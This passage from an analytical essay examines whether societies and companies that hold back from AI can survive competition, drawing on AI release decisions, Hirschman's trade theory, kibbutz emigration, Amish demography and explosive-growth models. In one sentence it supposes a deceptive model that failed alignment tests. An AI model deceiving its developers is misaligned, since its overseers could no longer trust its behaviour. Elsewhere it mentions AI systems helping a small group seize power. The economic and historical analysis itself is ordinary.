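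The decision drew criticism, including a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and had more than 1,000 signatures by late November. That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it had tested. The company had kept its technical position despite any damage to its reputation, although a test score does not measure lost customers.

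In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic therefore delayed general sales by about two months while it continued to develop and use the technology. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. If rivals were near the trend, a two-month wait would have used up less than a third of the lead. A leader in the 2013 model behaves this way when it knows that the next team is far behind.

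OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it altogether (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

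OpenAI went without one product for a few weeks and remained among the leading developers. The case suggests that a large company can reject a finished model without losing its position when a replacement is close. It does not show what would happen if successive replacements failed the same tests while competitors kept releasing their models. OpenAI could also have lost customers or faced lawsuits if it had released a deceptive model, so the decision may have been commercially sensible as well as cautious.

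All three decisions concern when and how to release AI, or what to promise about it. A company that permanently refused to build the most capable models would probably drop out of the rankings within a year or two, even if it had a steady income from something else. Studying only the leading AI companies therefore cannot show how often such firms survive.

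## Absorption through trade, emigration and culture

A society that holds back from using a technology can be absorbed without being conquered, much as a company that holds back can lose staff and customers without any rival attacking it. The Amish, a Christian group known today for refusing cars and mains electricity, began in Europe but no longer exist there as a separate church. Their last European congregation, at Ixheim in Germany, merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. In North America, however, the Amish now number more than 400,000, so absorption is not certain even for a small group surrounded by a much richer society.

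### Trade and unequal dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained two ways trade can give one country power over another. One is that imports make a country stronger. He called the other the influence effect. As the economic historian Barry Eichengreen describes it, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Few people noticed the book at the time, but it has become a founding text for the study of how governments use trade as a weapon.

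Absorption can begin when a large country pays well for a small neighbour's crops and the neighbour's farmers plant what the large country wants. After some years, losing that market would cause serious unemployment in the small country, while the large one could buy elsewhere. The large country may not have to threaten anyone, because the farmers will press their own government to stay on good terms. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Bulgaria joined Germany's side in 1941, although the German troops on its border and the prospect of new territory also influenced that decision.

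A society that forgoes a powerful technology becomes more exposed to this pressure as its share of the world economy falls. Suppose the restraining actor and its rival start with economies of the same size, but the restraining actor's grows at 1% a year and the rival's at 2%. If trade between them always equals 10% of the restraining actor's output, it also equals 10% of the rival's output at the start, but only 3.7% after a century and 0.07% after five centuries. The restraining actor still depends on the trade as much as it did at the start, while the rival could end it with very little loss to its own economy.

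The European Union's policy on genetically modified crops shows that an actor can depend on imports produced with a technology and still restrict the technology at home. The EU allows farmers to grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it grows in Spain and Portugal. More than half of the member states have banned even that. But the EU also imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly as animal feed and mostly from modified plants grown in the Americas. European livestock farmers therefore get much of the benefit of the technology, and European consumers eat meat and dairy from animals raised on modified feed.

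Trading partners have made the EU relax its rules on importing genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the EU had stopped approving these crops, and a panel ruled in their favour in 2006. In 2009 European ports turned away American soya because it contained traces of modified maize that the EU had not approved. Feed companies warned of shortages, and in 2011 the EU began to accept feed containing up to 0.1% of certain unapproved crops.

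The limits on growing modified crops have nevertheless lasted for more than 25 years. The EU is in a much better position than Bulgaria was, because it can buy from several competing exporters that want to keep one of their largest customers. It also gives up little by this restraint, because imported feed is a good substitute for modified crops grown at home. The case is weak evidence about a country that refuses to use a technology at all, or that can get the technology's products from only one supplier.

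### Why the most productive people leave first

Emigration weakens a society most when the people who contribute most to it leave. Suppose that five people produce goods worth 150, 120, 100, 80 and 50, and share the total equally, so each gets 100. Outside, each could earn the full value of what they produce, but moving costs 30. At first only the most productive person gains by leaving. The equal share then falls to 87.5. The second most productive person was better off staying before, but could now earn 32.5 more outside. That is just over the cost of moving, so this person leaves too, and the share falls to about 77. The third person could earn only about 23 more outside and stays, so the departures stop, but the remaining three have lost nearly a quarter of their income. If moving had cost 60, nobody would have left.

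A society that refuses a technology can face this problem even if it does not share income equally. If the technology raises pay abroad most for engineers and doctors, they give up the most by staying. When they leave, staying becomes more expensive for everyone else, because fewer taxpayers are left to pay for the same roads, schools and army. But emigrants may send money home, and if they were the people who most disliked the restraint, the remaining population is more willing to keep it.

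The best data on this come from the kibbutzim, Israeli communities whose founders abolished private property and shared income equally. The kibbutzim gave up using pay to reward skill and effort, but they did not refuse modern technology. They built factories, and for many years had a higher standard of living than the Israeli average. They are a useful test because members could leave for an Israeli city at any time, without needing a visa or a new language.

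Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, linked individuals' answers in Israel's 1983 and 1995 censuses. Of 3,768 people who lived in a kibbutz in 1983, 986 had left by 1995. He had education and occupation data for 1,655 members aged 15 to 54, of whom 397 left.

| Characteristic in 1983 | Members who left by 1995 | Members who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| At least a high school diploma | 54% | 48% |
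| Low-skilled occupation | 13% | 23% |

These percentages imply that about 15% of members in low-skilled jobs left, compared with 26% of the rest. The difference by education is much smaller, with 26% of those with a diploma leaving and 22% of those without. The raw figures could partly reflect age, since young people move more than older people, but Abramitzky also used a statistical model that allows for such differences and still found that the more able tended to leave. Educated people also left other rural areas of Israel for the cities. The pattern was stronger in the kibbutzim, although kibbutz members were less likely to leave overall.

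Newcomers made the problem slightly worse. People who joined a kibbutz between 1983 and 1995 had earned about 20% less than people who did not join. Very few people joined, partly because a central office screened applicants and turned away those with especially little education or skill.

Earlier researchers had mostly failed to find a brain drain. One group followed a high school class for seven years and saw no difference in talent between those who left and those who stayed. Such small samples could easily miss a gap as modest as the one in the census data. That gap is large enough to matter over decades, but it implies a steady loss rather than the rapid unravelling a simple model can produce.

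In the late 1990s many kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work. By 2003 only 39 of the 268 still shared equally, three had given up equality altogether, and most had chosen something in between. Competition from the cities was one reason and debt was another. The kibbutz movement had borrowed heavily when inflation was high, and in the mid-1980s it owed more than $5 billion. Poorer kibbutzim were more likely to reform. Those in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing, so socialist conviction slowed the change but didn't prevent it in most places.

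The kibbutzim's share of Israel's Jewish population also declined throughout the second half of the twentieth century, from more than 5% in 1952 to less than 2.5% in 2000. The decline began long before their own population fell. Their membership rose from about 69,000 in the early 1950s to about 125,000 in 1990, but the rest of the country grew faster.

### How the young come to prefer the outside world

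The founders of a community that limits its use of technology choose its way of life, usually after rejecting another, but their children are born into it. The children see what outsiders own and may come to judge themselves by outsiders' standards of success. If their friends admire a degree or a car more than loyalty to the community, staying means giving up status as well as comfort. Parents who fear losing their children then relax the rules, and each concession makes the next one seem smaller.

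Kibbutz members tried hard to prevent this. Their children slept in separate houses and went to schools that taught cooperation and socialism. For many years the kibbutzim did not allow members to go to college. By the 1970s they permitted study in fields the community needed, such as agronomy, and members later demanded the right to study whatever they liked. Each generation was less committed to the founders' ideals than the one before. Teaching the young to value a way of life was therefore not enough to preserve it, even though the community had unusual control over their upbringing.

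It is less clear that fading belief drove people out. In the research that Abramitzky reviewed, members with weaker ideological commitment were no more likely to leave than others. Some of the change in values may have followed the change in rules. According to a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022), members became more supportive of open labour markets after their kibbutz reformed its pay. The researchers suggest that better living standards and a better work ethic may have won people over, including older and less educated members whose relative income stood to fall. If so, a community that gives up restraint under financial pressure may soon no longer want to restore it.

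### The growth of the Amish

The Amish reject more of the modern world than the kibbutzim ever did, and their population is growing fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, up 32% from about 318,000 in 2017. In the past year the Amish founded 43 settlements in North America, and none dissolved. The count includes only groups that still travel by horse and buggy, and a congregation that adopts cars is dropped from it, so the increase is in people who practise the restraint.

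Nearly all Amish population growth comes from births. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children, compared with 1.5 for American women as a whole, and that about 85% of people born Amish stay. Conversion contributes almost nothing. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories, covering about 90% of the Amish in North America, for everyone who had joined from outside over roughly a century. They found 154 people, many of whom later left, according to Amish America's *Study*.

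The Amish can lose members constantly and still grow because they have many children and most of them stay. If women have 6.1 children on average and 85% of the children stay, each generation is about 2.6 times as large as the last (6.1 × 0.85 ÷ 2), ignoring deaths in childhood. The Amish could lose two-thirds of their children and still keep their population roughly steady. A community with the American average of 1.5 children per woman would shrink by a quarter each generation even if nobody left, and by 36% if 85% of the children stayed.

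Growing wealth in the outside world has not drawn more of the Amish away. In the Geauga settlement in north-eastern Ohio, about 30% of adult children born in the late 1920s left the church, but only about 5% of those born in the late 1960s did. Over the same period, most of the settlement's men moved from farming to wage work, which ought to have brought them closer to their neighbours' way of life. The families most inclined to leave may already have gone. The gap between Amish and ordinary American life may also have become so wide that fewer young people could imagine crossing it.

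### Can fertility make restraint competitive?

If restraining actors have many more children than their rivals and keep most of them in the group, selection favours restraint. The Amish are now about 0.12% of the American population. If they continued to grow three percentage points a year faster than everyone else, they would make up half the population in about 220 years. With an advantage of two points, it would take about 335 years.

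Hardly any such trend lasts that long. Among the Hutterites, another Christian group descended from the same movement as the Amish, women who married in the 1950s had 10.4 children on average, but those who married between 1985 and 1995 had only 4.8, according to Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish*. Family size has held up better among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, even though fewer of the men there now farm. In nearly every other society, families have shrunk as people left farming. Growth may already be slowing in the Amish population as a whole. It was about 2.5% in the past year, compared with an average of about 3.1% a year since 2017, though one year's estimate is not precise enough to establish a trend.

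Whether refusing technology causes the large families is also uncertain. A religion that values children and obedience could produce both the refusal and the large families, so a secular country that gave up a technology would have no particular reason to expect more births. Hutterites drive modern tractors and the Amish mostly do not, which fits the idea that restraint keeps fertility high, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Anderson says that researchers still lack good statistical models of why a few American religious groups kept having many children when everybody else stopped.

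The Amish rarely run for office and have no wish to direct what other Americans build. Their population could therefore double several times without slowing the development of any technology outside their settlements.

### What the surrounding country provides

The Amish are pacifists and do not serve as soldiers. The United States defends their land, and its police and courts protect their property. They sell furniture and food to outsiders, buy tools and cloth from modern factories, hire drivers for long journeys and use modern hospitals. Their life expectancy is 81.2 years, slightly higher than the American average, and would be hard to achieve with only the medicine they could produce themselves.

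The US government has also made exceptions for the Amish. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension system, which they object to on religious grounds. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. A less tolerant government could have made the Amish way of life much harder to pass on.

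The history of the Mennonites in Russia suggests what happens when protection ends. Like the Amish, to whom they are closely related, Mennonites are pacifists. Catherine the Great invited them to settle in what is now Ukraine, and the government promised that they would never have to serve in the army. When it withdrew that promise in the 1870s, about a third of them emigrated to North America. Those who stayed prospered until the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, when armed bands killed hundreds of them. Soviet collectivisation then destroyed what remained of their separate communities.

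Land also matters. The Amish in Europe lived scattered among other people, often as tenants, and could seldom form settlements of their own. In America they could buy farms next to one another. Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland and rural isolation among the main reasons for starting new settlements. One group moved to Argentina in 2015, but the community later broke up.

The Amish show that a community that restrains its use of technology can resist absorption for centuries inside a country that uses the technology on its behalf, but not that a whole country could live this way among rivals. The arrangement works partly because the Amish are few. If half of all Americans refused to serve in the army, train as doctors or work with advanced technology, the other half would each have to do twice as much of this work, and might become less willing to make exceptions.

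### Restricting AI and buying it from abroad

A country that forbids its own companies to develop powerful AI, but lets people rent AI from foreign providers, would give up development but not use, which is roughly the EU's position on modified crops. How much it would lose depends on how much of the benefit goes to the developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) cites Microsoft estimates in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the countries with the highest share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, while the United States came 24th. A country can therefore use AI widely without leading in its development, although heavy use alone does not prove that its economy is gaining much.

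Dependence is more dangerous with AI than with soya. An importer can store several months' supply of animal feed, but a company that rents an AI model over the internet loses it as soon as the provider cuts off access. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American companies control much of the world's software and cloud infrastructure, and that most countries currently start with American platforms when they develop or deploy AI. In late 2025, a cut-off would still have done limited damage. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, 27% were not using AI at all and only 7% were using it significantly. A cut-off will do more harm as companies reorganise their work around AI, just as Bulgaria's farmers became more vulnerable when they adapted their crops to German demand.

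Buyers have some leverage too. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls to get back into the market. A country can also download a published model and run it on its own computers. No provider could then withdraw the model, though the country would still need foreign chips. Making something that the AI powers need may be the most reliable protection. The United States sells advanced chips that China wants, and relies on China for critical minerals, so each can hurt the other. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but it is home to the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

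Emigration would be harder to manage. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, 32% for American ones and 31% for those in all other countries combined. Private investment in AI is even more concentrated. In 2024 it was $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, although the Chinese figure leaves out heavy government spending. Countries other than the United States and China therefore struggle to keep their researchers even without restricting AI. A ban on developing AI would give those researchers a much stronger reason to leave, since the work they trained for would be illegal at home.

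The emigration of experts in advanced AI could weaken the ban's safeguards as well as the economy. Officials need these experts to inspect foreign systems, judge whether they are safe and negotiate with the companies that sell them. A country that has lost most of them may have to take a foreign provider's word that its systems are safe. A country could reduce the loss by paying well for work on AI safety and inspection, but this would probably appeal to only some of the people who wanted to build AI.

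### Barriers to absorption and their cost in freedom

The most effective barriers have been closed borders. Tokugawa Japan forbade its subjects to travel abroad on pain of death and kept the ban for more than two centuries, lifting it only after American warships had forced the country open. About 2.7 million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. The Wall stopped nearly all of this emigration, but at least 140 people died at it, and it did not make people want to stay. The border opened in November 1989, and within a year East Germany had become part of West Germany.

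Kibbutz members were free to leave, but they left with almost nothing because they owned no house, had no savings, and had parents with nothing to give them. This probably explains why they left less often than people in other rural areas. The limits on higher education also made it harder to find good work in a city. Unlike their parents, who had chosen the kibbutz as adults, the children had not accepted these conditions.

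The Amish let young people decide in their late teens or early twenties whether to be baptised. Those who decline can usually keep in touch with their families, but those who join and later leave may face shunning, in which relatives and friends limit contact. Young people decide about baptism with eight years of schooling, and they often speak a German dialect at home and know few outsiders well. In the *Yoder* case, Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered only the parents' wishes, although the children's future was at stake.

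Protecting a country against trade pressure usually requires money more than limits on freedom. A government can buy from several suppliers, keep stocks and support domestic producers of essential goods. It can also pay skilled people more to stay while leaving them free to emigrate, but this gets more expensive as the outside world gets richer. A country whose rivals grow only slightly faster might be able to afford this for generations.

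## How fast AI-driven growth raises the price of holding back

A country may be able to protect its industries and pay its engineers to stay if its rivals grow only one percentage point a year faster than it does. But if it grows 3% a year while an initially equal rival grows 30%, its economy will be about a hundredth the size of the rival's after 20 years. Some economists think AI that can replace human labour could cause growth that fast, though most expect far less.

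### How AI could speed up growth

Economies produce goods with labour and with capital, such as machines and buildings. A country can turn part of its output into more machines, but not into more workers, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Rich countries have therefore grown mainly by making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts this productivity growth at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

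AI and robots that could do every job would remove this limit, because output could then buy more labour, which would make more output. Trammell and Korinek's simplest model is:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers and B is how much each worker produces. A can be read as the number of machines that one machine builds in a year. If A stays the same, the number of machines grows at a steady rate and output grows exponentially. If research also raises A, growth becomes superexponential. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

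Scarce land and minerals would slow this down. In a version of the model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of technological progress and α is the share of income that goes to inputs people can keep adding to. Today α is about 33%, because workers earn most of the rest. Full automation would raise it to about 95%, leaving 5% for land. Technological progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%, but growth would stay at that rate rather than keep accelerating.

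Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. They wrote this review before they co-founded Mechanize. From estimates of how much computation the human brain does, they calculate that an AI worker might cost about $15,000, which is cheap enough for explosive growth if the economy reinvests a fifth of its output. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

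### The cost of a five-year delay

Suppose two countries have equal economies, and one starts growing five years after the other. Once both are growing at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant.

| Annual growth | Leader's output ÷ delaying country's output | Delaying country's share of the total | Delay that would leave it half the leader's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.16 | 46% | 23 years |
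| 30% | 3.7 | 21% | 2.6 years |
| 100% (output doubles) | 32 | 3% | 1 year |

The table assumes that the delaying country does not grow while it waits. If it grows at 3% a year instead, the ratios in the last two rows fall to 3.2 and 28.

At 3% annual growth, a government can spend five years studying a technology and lose little. If AI doubles output every year, a government that rules it out for one four-year term leaves its successor with an economy one-sixteenth the size it could have been. The distinction between delay and lasting restraint, which matters a great deal at ordinary growth rates, would then matter much less.

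### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone in his essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The norm against territorial conquest would not protect other countries from this, since the leader would not need to take their land.

If every country grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Under superexponential growth, a larger economy can grow faster because it is larger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

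Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The equation implies that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. If k = 0.02, a country with an initial output of 1 starts out growing at 2% a year, and one with an initial output of 0.5 starts out growing at 1%.

| Year | Larger country's output | Its growth rate | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
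|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 0.83 | 6 |
| 45 | 10 | 20% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 0.98 | 51 |

The smaller country almost doubles its output in 49 years, but its share of total output falls from a third to 2%. The share is still a quarter after the first 25 years, so the country's government could go a generation without seeing much cause for alarm.

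The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so growth would have to depart from the curve before then. The last rows show only what happens if growth follows the curve for long enough. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate this way, and he thinks it could eventually double in weeks.

Under this kind of growth, a country that starts late also falls further behind over time. If two countries both start with an output of 1, but one joins the curve five years late, the leader's output is 11% larger in year 5, twice as large in year 45, and six times as large in year 49.

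### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to this argument, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried on its own to outgrow everyone else, the others could form a bloc with the remaining 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

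The United States might reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is 25%, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%, close to Davidson's own estimate of about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. A country that held back would have less to fear inside such a bloc than outside it, because it could sell the bloc minerals or manual labour and share in its growth.

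But no country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to rebuild stages of production that now take place abroad before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

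This reply depends on a break in trade hurting everyone equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the break cuts its output to a third of its previous level while leaving the others unharmed. Its share drops to 33%, and the others can outgrow it. A small country that supplies something irreplaceable could therefore deter the leader from cutting it off, at least until the leader learns to make the product itself.

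### Diffusion, delay and refusal

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can buy, copy or steal technologies that the leader had to invent. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals who buy access to a model can also train their own systems on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

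The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by renting out their systems abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to make advanced robots in existing factories. Germany then has robots that can build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its companies badly want to make, and risk losing the business to Chinese competitors.

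Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed, and frontier AI has also been hard to keep exclusive. A Microsoft report cited in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven countries had models among the top 200, and that the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. If a country's whole economy were 11 months behind the leader's, the leader's economy would be 3% larger at 3% annual growth, 27% larger at 30% growth, and nearly twice as large if output doubled every year.

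Diffusion helps a country that delays because it can later adopt what others have invented. Suppose three countries start at the same size and the leader grows at 30% a year. The second holds back for five years, growing at 3%, then copies the leader's technology and grows at 45%. It catches up about 11 years after it starts copying. By then, a third country that refuses the technology permanently and keeps growing at 3% is about a fortieth of the leader's size.

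The third country has the same access to the technology as the second but will not use it. It can still benefit from some results of AI research, such as a new drug or a better battery, if it is willing to make them without AI. But the growth in this scenario comes mainly from machines that replace workers, which the country refuses to use. The spread of the technology may even leave it worse off, because more of its neighbours will have the technology.

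A country that delays also cannot be sure of catching up. After decades of rapid growth, China's output per person in 2022 was still little more than a third of the American level. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that developing countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models themselves, but that they have to adapt the tools they import to local languages and institutions. A country that wants to be able to adopt AI later would benefit from maintaining its power grid, computer networks and technical education in the meantime.

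The leader could also try to stop others from copying it. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort that many Americans would oppose because it would make their own country and friendly democracies poorer. He suggests it might happen anyway if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. China could lead a similar bloc. A country that had delayed and was outside the bloc might then no longer be able to buy the technology it had planned to adopt.

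### Splinter groups and single companies

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

Davidson doubts that the fear of being excluded next would stop a bloc held together by a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away. Members might also accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises to stay together. These replies are plausible, but governments in an alliance of democracies change every few years, and a member that later turned against the others would know how to exclude them.

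He also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, possibly before competitors caught up with its AI. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then.

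Davidson at first expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because AI might greatly improve its own software before the industrial expansion began. He still thinks a company is less likely to succeed than a country, because the company's government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He adds that the country might make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space.

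### The case against explosive growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He attributes this to "weak links", the slow or scarce tasks that limit everything that depends on them.

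Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed:

New output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy made up of those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task remains essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software, which is 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than 20%.

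The result depends heavily on what happens to the people and machines that AI replaces. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model but let them all move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and only a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold without the move. Allowing the same move in Jones and Tonetti's example would raise the gain from cognitive automation to nearly 80%. In practice the figure would probably be lower, since former accountants cannot all become good electricians or nurses.

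Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A five-year delay would leave a country behind by a factor of 1.13 at 2.5% growth and 1.6 at 10%.

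Other economists think research itself could drive explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help researchers in others and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation spreads quickly enough.

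The simulation may overstate the benefit of more researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and recombine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are billions of them. The analysis rejects that assumption but still describes a technological explosion as probable.

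Regulation could also slow growth. For example, a law requiring a person to supervise AI in hospitals or courts deliberately creates a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to maintain it together for decades while AI became cheaper to train and the rewards for abandoning the rules grew. But even partial regulation by the leading powers would reduce a more cautious country's losses, because those losses depend on how fast its rivals grow.

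Most economists do not expect AI to cause explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, reports that the 69 economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots that do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. They cited slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population.

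At 7% growth, a five-year delay would leave a country behind by a factor of 1.4, which is serious but recoverable. The survey closed in February 2026, before much of this year's progress in AI. That progress would not necessarily change the forecasts, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI and less about when it would arrive. History is a limited guide to those effects, since no earlier invention could do all the work that people do.

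### Growth and gaps between countries in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The average since 1947 is 3.1%. AI investment contributed to the increase, but Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written when the estimate was still 3.4%, noted that much of this spending went on imports and so added less to American output.

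Spending on data centres raises output before anyone uses them to produce more. Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is replacing labour on a large scale, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows only an ordinary rise over the year to the third quarter. These figures do not rule out a later acceleration. In the hyperbolic example above, the larger country is still growing at only 4% after 25 years, halfway to the point where the formula breaks down.

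Differences in access to AI are already large. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to the White House. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many poor ones. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study of 56 economies for the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that generative AI will probably widen income gaps in the near term. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect growth differences to persist even if poor countries become better prepared and get better access.

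These countries are not exercising restraint, since many of them lack the electricity and internet connections that AI requires. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable power. Their experience may show what a country loses by going without AI, but a rich country that refused it would start with better schools, more capital and stronger institutions.

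The European Union is a closer example of how a rich economy fares when others outgrow it. Its share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, which implies that the rest of the world grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster. The EU remained rich and independent, and its governments had 45 years to adjust. If the rest of the world grew at 30% a year and the EU at 3%, its share would fall by the same amount in about three and a half years.

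## When reckless actors destroy themselves

An actor that adopts a technology benefits from growing faster than its rivals only if it survives. A colony that engineers dangerous viruses may do better than its neighbours for decades and then be destroyed when one of the viruses escapes. If such disasters happen often enough, the neighbours that refused the technology will take over the region, and selection will favour restraint. The fifth premise of the competitive argument, that adopting actors do not ruin themselves first, would then be false.

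### Growth minus ruin

Suppose the colonies in a lineage found new ones at a rate b and collapse at a rate d. After t years the expected number of colonies is:

N(t) = N0·e^((b − d)t)

A reckless lineage's growth rate is the rate at which it founds new actors minus the rate at which they destroy themselves, so the lineage grows when the first rate is higher. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright et al., 2014) applies the same condition to space. Humanity could keep spreading through the galaxy even if colonies sometimes died out, as long as successful launches were usually more frequent than extinctions.

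A restrained lineage outgrows a reckless one if the technology adds more to the ruin rate than to the founding rate. In this example it adds two percentage points to founding and 3.5 to ruin:

| | Reckless colonies | Restrained colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Founding rate per year | 5% | 3% |
| Ruin rate per year | 4% | 0.5% |
| Net growth per year | 1% | 2.5% |
| Average life of a colony | 25 years | 200 years |
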